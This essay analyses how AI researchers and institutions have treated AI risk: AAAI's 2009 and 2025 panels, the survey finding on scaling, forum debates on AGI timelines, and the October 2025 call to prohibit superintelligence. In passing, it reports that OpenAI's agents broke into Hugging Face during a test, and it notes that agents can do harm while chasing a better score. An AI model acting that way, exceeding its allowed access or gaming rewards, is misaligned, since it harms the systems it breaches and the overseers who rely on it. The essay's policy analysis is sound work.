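| Research priorities (2015) | Credible enough to justify research | Mainly researchers, with governments on legal and policy questions | Work on verification, validity, security and control |
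| Pause letter (March 2023) | Yes | AI laboratories first, then governments if the laboratories don't pause | Stop training more powerful systems for six months, and agree on safety rules |
| AAAI leaders' letter (2023) | Not mentioned | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Expand work on safety, ethics and social effects |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Not mentioned, but extinction is | Not specified | Not specified |

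The signatories of the extinction statement warned of the worst outcome, but they asked for no particular measure. Only the pause letter called for researchers to stop any of their work.

### The leaders as individuals

The leaders' letter could include only what all 19 signatories accepted, so it may have left out loss of control because they disagreed about it. The omission doesn't show that they thought the risk was fanciful. Selman signed the letter within days of asking for a pause, and Horvitz signed the extinction statement less than two months after the leaders' letter.

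The change is clearest in Horvitz's writing. In 2009 he and Selman reported their colleagues' doubts. By 2014 he was asking, in a paper that Russell and colleagues quote, whether a superintelligence that ignored human wishes was possible and what research would help people understand the danger. In 2024 Horvitz and colleagues listed "irrevocable losses of human control" among the catastrophes that deserved priority. They also wanted laws to keep developers from deploying powerful systems that did not meet due-diligence standards, a more specific demand than any in the leaders' letter.

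Three of the four people who wrote that list, Horvitz, Stone and Sheila McIlraith, had been on the 2008–09 panel. They may not have changed their minds, because the 2009 summary recorded only an overall mood, and any of them could have dissented from it. They could also have thought a disaster unlikely and still wanted people to study it. The documents show at most that these researchers came to treat the subject as a priority in public.

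### What had changed by 2025

The two presidential panels differed most clearly in how they treated loss of control. The 2009 panel presented it as a fear of the public and of science-fiction writers. In 2025 Conitzer and Russell argued that it was a real danger. Neither of them was on the earlier panel, so part of the change may be due to who wrote the chapter. The 2025 report also contains no advice to tell the public that extreme outcomes are unlikely.

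The two panels' recommendations differ much less than their views of the danger. Both panels wanted more research and paid close attention to criminal uses of AI. Neither asked for a pause or gave a numerical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

AAAI's role has hardly changed. It commissioned both panels and posted the leaders' letter on its website, but the signatories said their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. They also urged AAAI to do more about safety and ethics, which suggests they were not speaking for AAAI.

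AAAI does not appear to have issued a statement on AI risk since its March 2025 report. In November 2025 its announcements page contained only the leaders' letter and a notice about a licence for sharing code and models. In June 2026 its website menu listed the two presidential panels and two policy reports from the 1990s, with nothing newer on risk. That was a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the menu can't show whether AAAI responded to that summer's incidents.

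## How did safety researchers respond?

AI safety researchers who did not work on the AAAI report wrote very little about it. The known responses are a short forum post, a footnote in a briefing, and some essays by critics who think the AI safety movement expects AGI too soon. None replies in detail to the chapter on ethics and safety, the part closest to safety researchers' work. The critics used the 76% result to argue that people worry too much about AGI, and the replies to them depend largely on what conclusions that result can support.

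### A post, a footnote and a webinar

Van der Weij summarised the report on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss AI, and said that nobody seemed to have posted it anywhere. The post drew no replies. It listed hype, the diversity of methods, universities and geopolitics as other subjects in the report, but did not mention the chapter on ethics and safety.

METR cites the report once in its briefing on AGI, to support the statement that some people believe a few more years of scaling will achieve AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. In its passage on loss of control, METR relies on other sources, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government published two months before the AAAI report.

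This choice may explain why so few safety researchers responded. The report's brief argument about loss of control contained no new evidence, and safety researchers already knew it, often from Russell's own writing. The survey result on scaling was new, but it came without a date, so forecasters could do little with it.

Several of the best-known people interested in AI safety, including Russell, Conitzer, Horvitz and Bengio, helped write the report, so their opinions of it are not an outside response.

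In December 2025, AIhub posted a video of Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos discussing AGI, without a transcript or summary. The conversation was probably six months old by then, because UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced an AAAI webinar for 16 June with the same three speakers and moderator, Rossi. If the video is a recording of that webinar, it can't include their views on the models and public campaigns of the following months.

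### From "scaling won't work" to "AGI is far off"

The liveliest arguments about the result were on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have put a lot of money and effort into AI safety.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, told safety researchers that AGI was a long way off. Bouchard defined general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, rather than as a large collection of slowly learned skills, and argued that today's AI learns very slowly and that scaling won't fix this. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000.

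*Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, another post on the forum, lists the 76% result among its reasons for doubt. Its estimate is nearly the same as Bouchard's, so the two may not be independent. The post mainly criticizes how people in the movement choose whom to believe. A prediction that AGI is three years away is more exciting than one that it is eighty years away, so people repeat it more often, and someone who relies on the predictions they happen to hear will get a biased sample.

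That is a fair warning, but the 76% result doesn't come close to supporting an estimate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2032 is the chance that current methods produce it by then plus the chance that a new method does. A respondent who chose "very unlikely" might have meant 2%, which is 20 times that estimate, and one who chose "unlikely" might have meant 10% or more. The question had no deadline, so some of that chance belongs to the years after 2032, but nearly all of it would have to fall in those years to bring the estimate down to 1 in 1,000.

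The post also includes figures from AI Impacts' 2023 survey that count against its author's estimate. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037. This puts AGI later than many people in the movement expect, but makes it far more likely by 2032 than the author thinks. The author calls all such forecasts guesses, including the one in the post, but that estimate is unusually confident given the author's view that nobody can forecast AGI.

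The second part of the sum, the chance of a new method, depends on how quickly science can move. The post's author thinks AGI needs advances in fundamental science, and knows of no field that went from having no settled theory to working technology in only seven years. Nuclear weapons came close. Chemists in Berlin found evidence of fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, but physicists already had a good theory of the atom by 1938. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. The example shows that a discovery can lead to a dangerous technology very quickly, but not that this is likely to happen with AGI.

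Self-driving cars are the post's main example of AI that took longer than its makers promised. Waymo, Google's sister company, had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025, while the United States has 280 million vehicles in total. A commenter replied that the use of driverless taxis in California had grown eightfold in a year. Waymo's fleet grew by about 27% a year from 2020 to 2025, and at that rate it would take 30 years to reach 1% of American vehicles. At eightfold growth a year, it would take three and a half years, although rides in one state are a poor guide to the national fleet.

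The comparison with robotaxis is more useful for predicting when AI will replace workers than for judging whether it is dangerous. A robotaxi company has to make its cars reliable on ordinary streets before they can affect many people. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released them to customers.

### What if AGI does need a new method?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". According to the review, people who expect current methods to succeed also expect incremental improvements to the architecture (the basic design of the network). METR also credits recent progress to both better algorithms and scaling. Few people who expect AGI soon therefore expect scaling alone to produce it. The 76% result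 is evidence against them only if respondents counted such improvements as part of "current AI approaches".

Someone who accepts that AGI needs a fundamentally new method can still expect it soon, if today's AI can help researchers find one. METR mentions the possibility that systems short of AGI could automate a large part of AI research. The review describes a form of scepticism that rules out this route, in which current architectures might be unable to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could.

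The strong form of scepticism is much harder to defend. An AI system can help researchers find the crucial idea sooner without coming up with it. Suppose the right method is among 1,000 plausible ideas, and researchers can test 100 a year. They would need up to ten years. If AI wrote the code and ran the experiments so that they could test 500 a year, they would need at most two. The gain would be smaller if each test needed a lot of computing power, which faster programming can't supply, and there would be no gain if nobody had thought of the right idea. A sceptic therefore has to show that computing power or a lack of ideas is the real obstacle. The 76% in the survey were answering only whether scaling would succeed, so their answer can't settle this.

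The result may matter more for what safety researchers work on than for how much they worry. Many current safety techniques depend on particular features of LLMs. For example, guiding a model with instructions in plain English might not work on a system built on different principles. If most of AAAI's respondents are right, some of today's safety work will be of little use for AGI, and researchers might have only a short time to replace it once a new method appeared. That is a reason to put some effort into safety methods that don't depend on how a system works inside, such as limits on what it can access. None of the published responses to the report seems to have raised this.

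### Harm before AGI

Doubts about AGI would matter less if systems well short of it could also do great damage. METR writes that earlier systems could pose the dangers it associates with AGI to a lesser degree. It cites tests that OpenAI reported in 2024, in which people rated biological weapons instructions from OpenAI's latest models above experts' instructions 72% of the time. Xing's objection about the difficulty of laboratory work still applies.

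Conitzer and Russell gave two examples in AAAI's own report. Researchers reversed a single sign in a program for designing harmless molecules, which made it seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and it designed highly toxic ones. The program was a specialised tool, far from AGI. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas at the start of 2025 had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, although he could probably have found much the same information with a search engine.

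METR was more cautious about hacking, noting in a briefing from around mid-2025 that language models could not reliably solve professional-level security problems. Roughly a year later, agents attacked Hugging Face, and the effect on the company was the same whether or not they were on a path to AGI.

This reply works better for some dangers than for others. Criminals can misuse a limited system, and an agent can do harm while trying to get a better score. Permanent loss of control over civilisation seems to require much more capable AI, so someone who thinks such AI is a century away can reasonably give that danger less attention.

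### Is talk of danger a sales pitch?

Kersting, the AAAI fellow who suspected companies of a commercial motive, thought the same motive lay behind both their warnings and their promises. He told Barfield that their message amounted to "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on the company. He could understand the fear of losing control of AI, but thought computers would take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever did. He was far more worried about discrimination by systems already in use.

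Conitzer and Russell had already answered part of this by questioning whether companies gain much from predicting the end of humanity. In the same article, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a reply that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if AGI arrives much later than Altman and Amodei expect, he said, it "would be the biggest thing that would ever happen". He argued that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, or of another giant pandemic. He conceded that politicians and the public find this hard to take seriously because it sounds like science fiction.

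His argument justifies some planning but doesn't show how much. Kersting could accept it and still want work on discrimination to get most of the money.

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) compared a coming crash in AI shares to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Bouchard did not expect a crash to end the movement's funding, but hoped it would make people reconsider their beliefs.

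However, a crash would be weak evidence about AGI, because share prices depend on profits, and companies can lose money on a technology that works if competition keeps prices low. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that high share prices don't require much chance of AGI either, since models that made most office workers more productive would be very valuable.

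The same commenter argued that if 24% of experts thought current methods would lead to AGI, that was likely enough to justify the movement's money and concern. The commenter then wondered whether some respondents had answered "don't know". That doubt was justified, because the 24% are the people who did not choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and some of them may have had no opinion.

The argument still works with weaker assumptions. Suppose the 76% gave scaling, on average, a 5% chance of producing AGI and the other respondents gave it 30%. The average across all respondents would be 11% (0.76 × 5 + 0.24 × 30). If AGI had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the risk through this route alone would be about 1%. Few people would ignore a 1% risk to everyone alive, though they could disagree strongly about what to give up to reduce it.

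### Which experts to believe

People on both sides of the debate about AGI are tempted to quote experts only when the experts agree with them. *The case for AGI by 2030*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, prompted a long argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2025. Its author gave little weight to AI Impacts' survey of researchers, because building AI and forecasting it are different skills. The researchers' answers also seemed inconsistent. In 2023 they had predicted that AI would not manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably already do so.

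Critics pointed out that the article opened with predictions from Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They argued that if researchers are poor forecasters, chief executives with a financial interest in AI are unlikely to be better. The author replied that it was reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years, but agreed that one should not defer to it entirely.

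The author also wrote that the date matters so much to people who work on AI safety because, in the author's experience, nothing makes people take AI risk more seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. Someone trying to recruit safety researchers therefore has a reason to favour early dates, just as a company seeking investors does. The author had a financial interest too, having invested heavily on the assumption that AI would advance quickly.

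The objection that researchers are bad at predicting the future applies equally to AAAI's survey. Sceptics who defer to AI researchers about scaling should also consider the risk estimates they gave AI Impacts, and safety campaigners who quote those estimates can't use the objection to dismiss AAAI's 76% figure. It is simplest to accept both results as rough evidence of what researchers believe.

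People who expect AGI to arrive late can also expect AI to matter a great deal. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes a study in which most experts doubted that AI would reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030. The average expert still predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by then, and that by 2040 it would be the technology of the century, as important as electricity.

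### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Seven months after AAAI published its report, the Future of Life Institute released a statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio among others, that seems at first to directly challenge the 70% of respondents who opposed a halt to AGI research. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) quotes the statement's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met.

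| | Proposal in AAAI's survey | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Research on AGI | Development of superintelligence |
| Until when | AGI can be made fully safe and controllable | Scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| Response | 70% of those who answered opposed it | More than 100,000 people signed |

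SiliconANGLE's headline refers to AGI, but the signatories asked for a ban on superintelligence. A respondent could therefore have opposed the halt in AAAI's survey and signed the October statement without contradiction, if they wanted researchers to build machines as capable as people but no more capable. Stopping there may be hard, though. METR thinks AGI could lead to superintelligence, especially if AI systems take over AI research. Someone who expects superintelligence within months of AGI would see little practical difference between the two proposals.

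Unlike full control, which is a property of the system, scientific consensus is a condition that a survey of scientists could measure, at least in principle. A survey that relies on volunteers, as AAAI's did, would not be good enough, because companies and campaigners would both have a strong reason to get their own supporters to take part. The statement's single sentence also does not specify whether "broad" agreement means 60% of scientists or 95%.

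The condition requiring public support gives ordinary people a veto over development, which AAAI's question did not mention. According to the institute's own polling of American adults, the public had not agreed to let development go ahead.

The numbers in the last row of the table are not comparable. A petition counts only supporters, and many of the 100,000 signatures reported by Gizmodo came from people with no background in AI. AAAI's question recorded both support and opposition, mostly from people who work in the field. The petition shows that a ban has many committed supporters, including five Nobel laureates and one current employee each from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not evidence that AI researchers changed their minds between March and October. To find that out, AAAI would have to ask its own respondents about the October wording.
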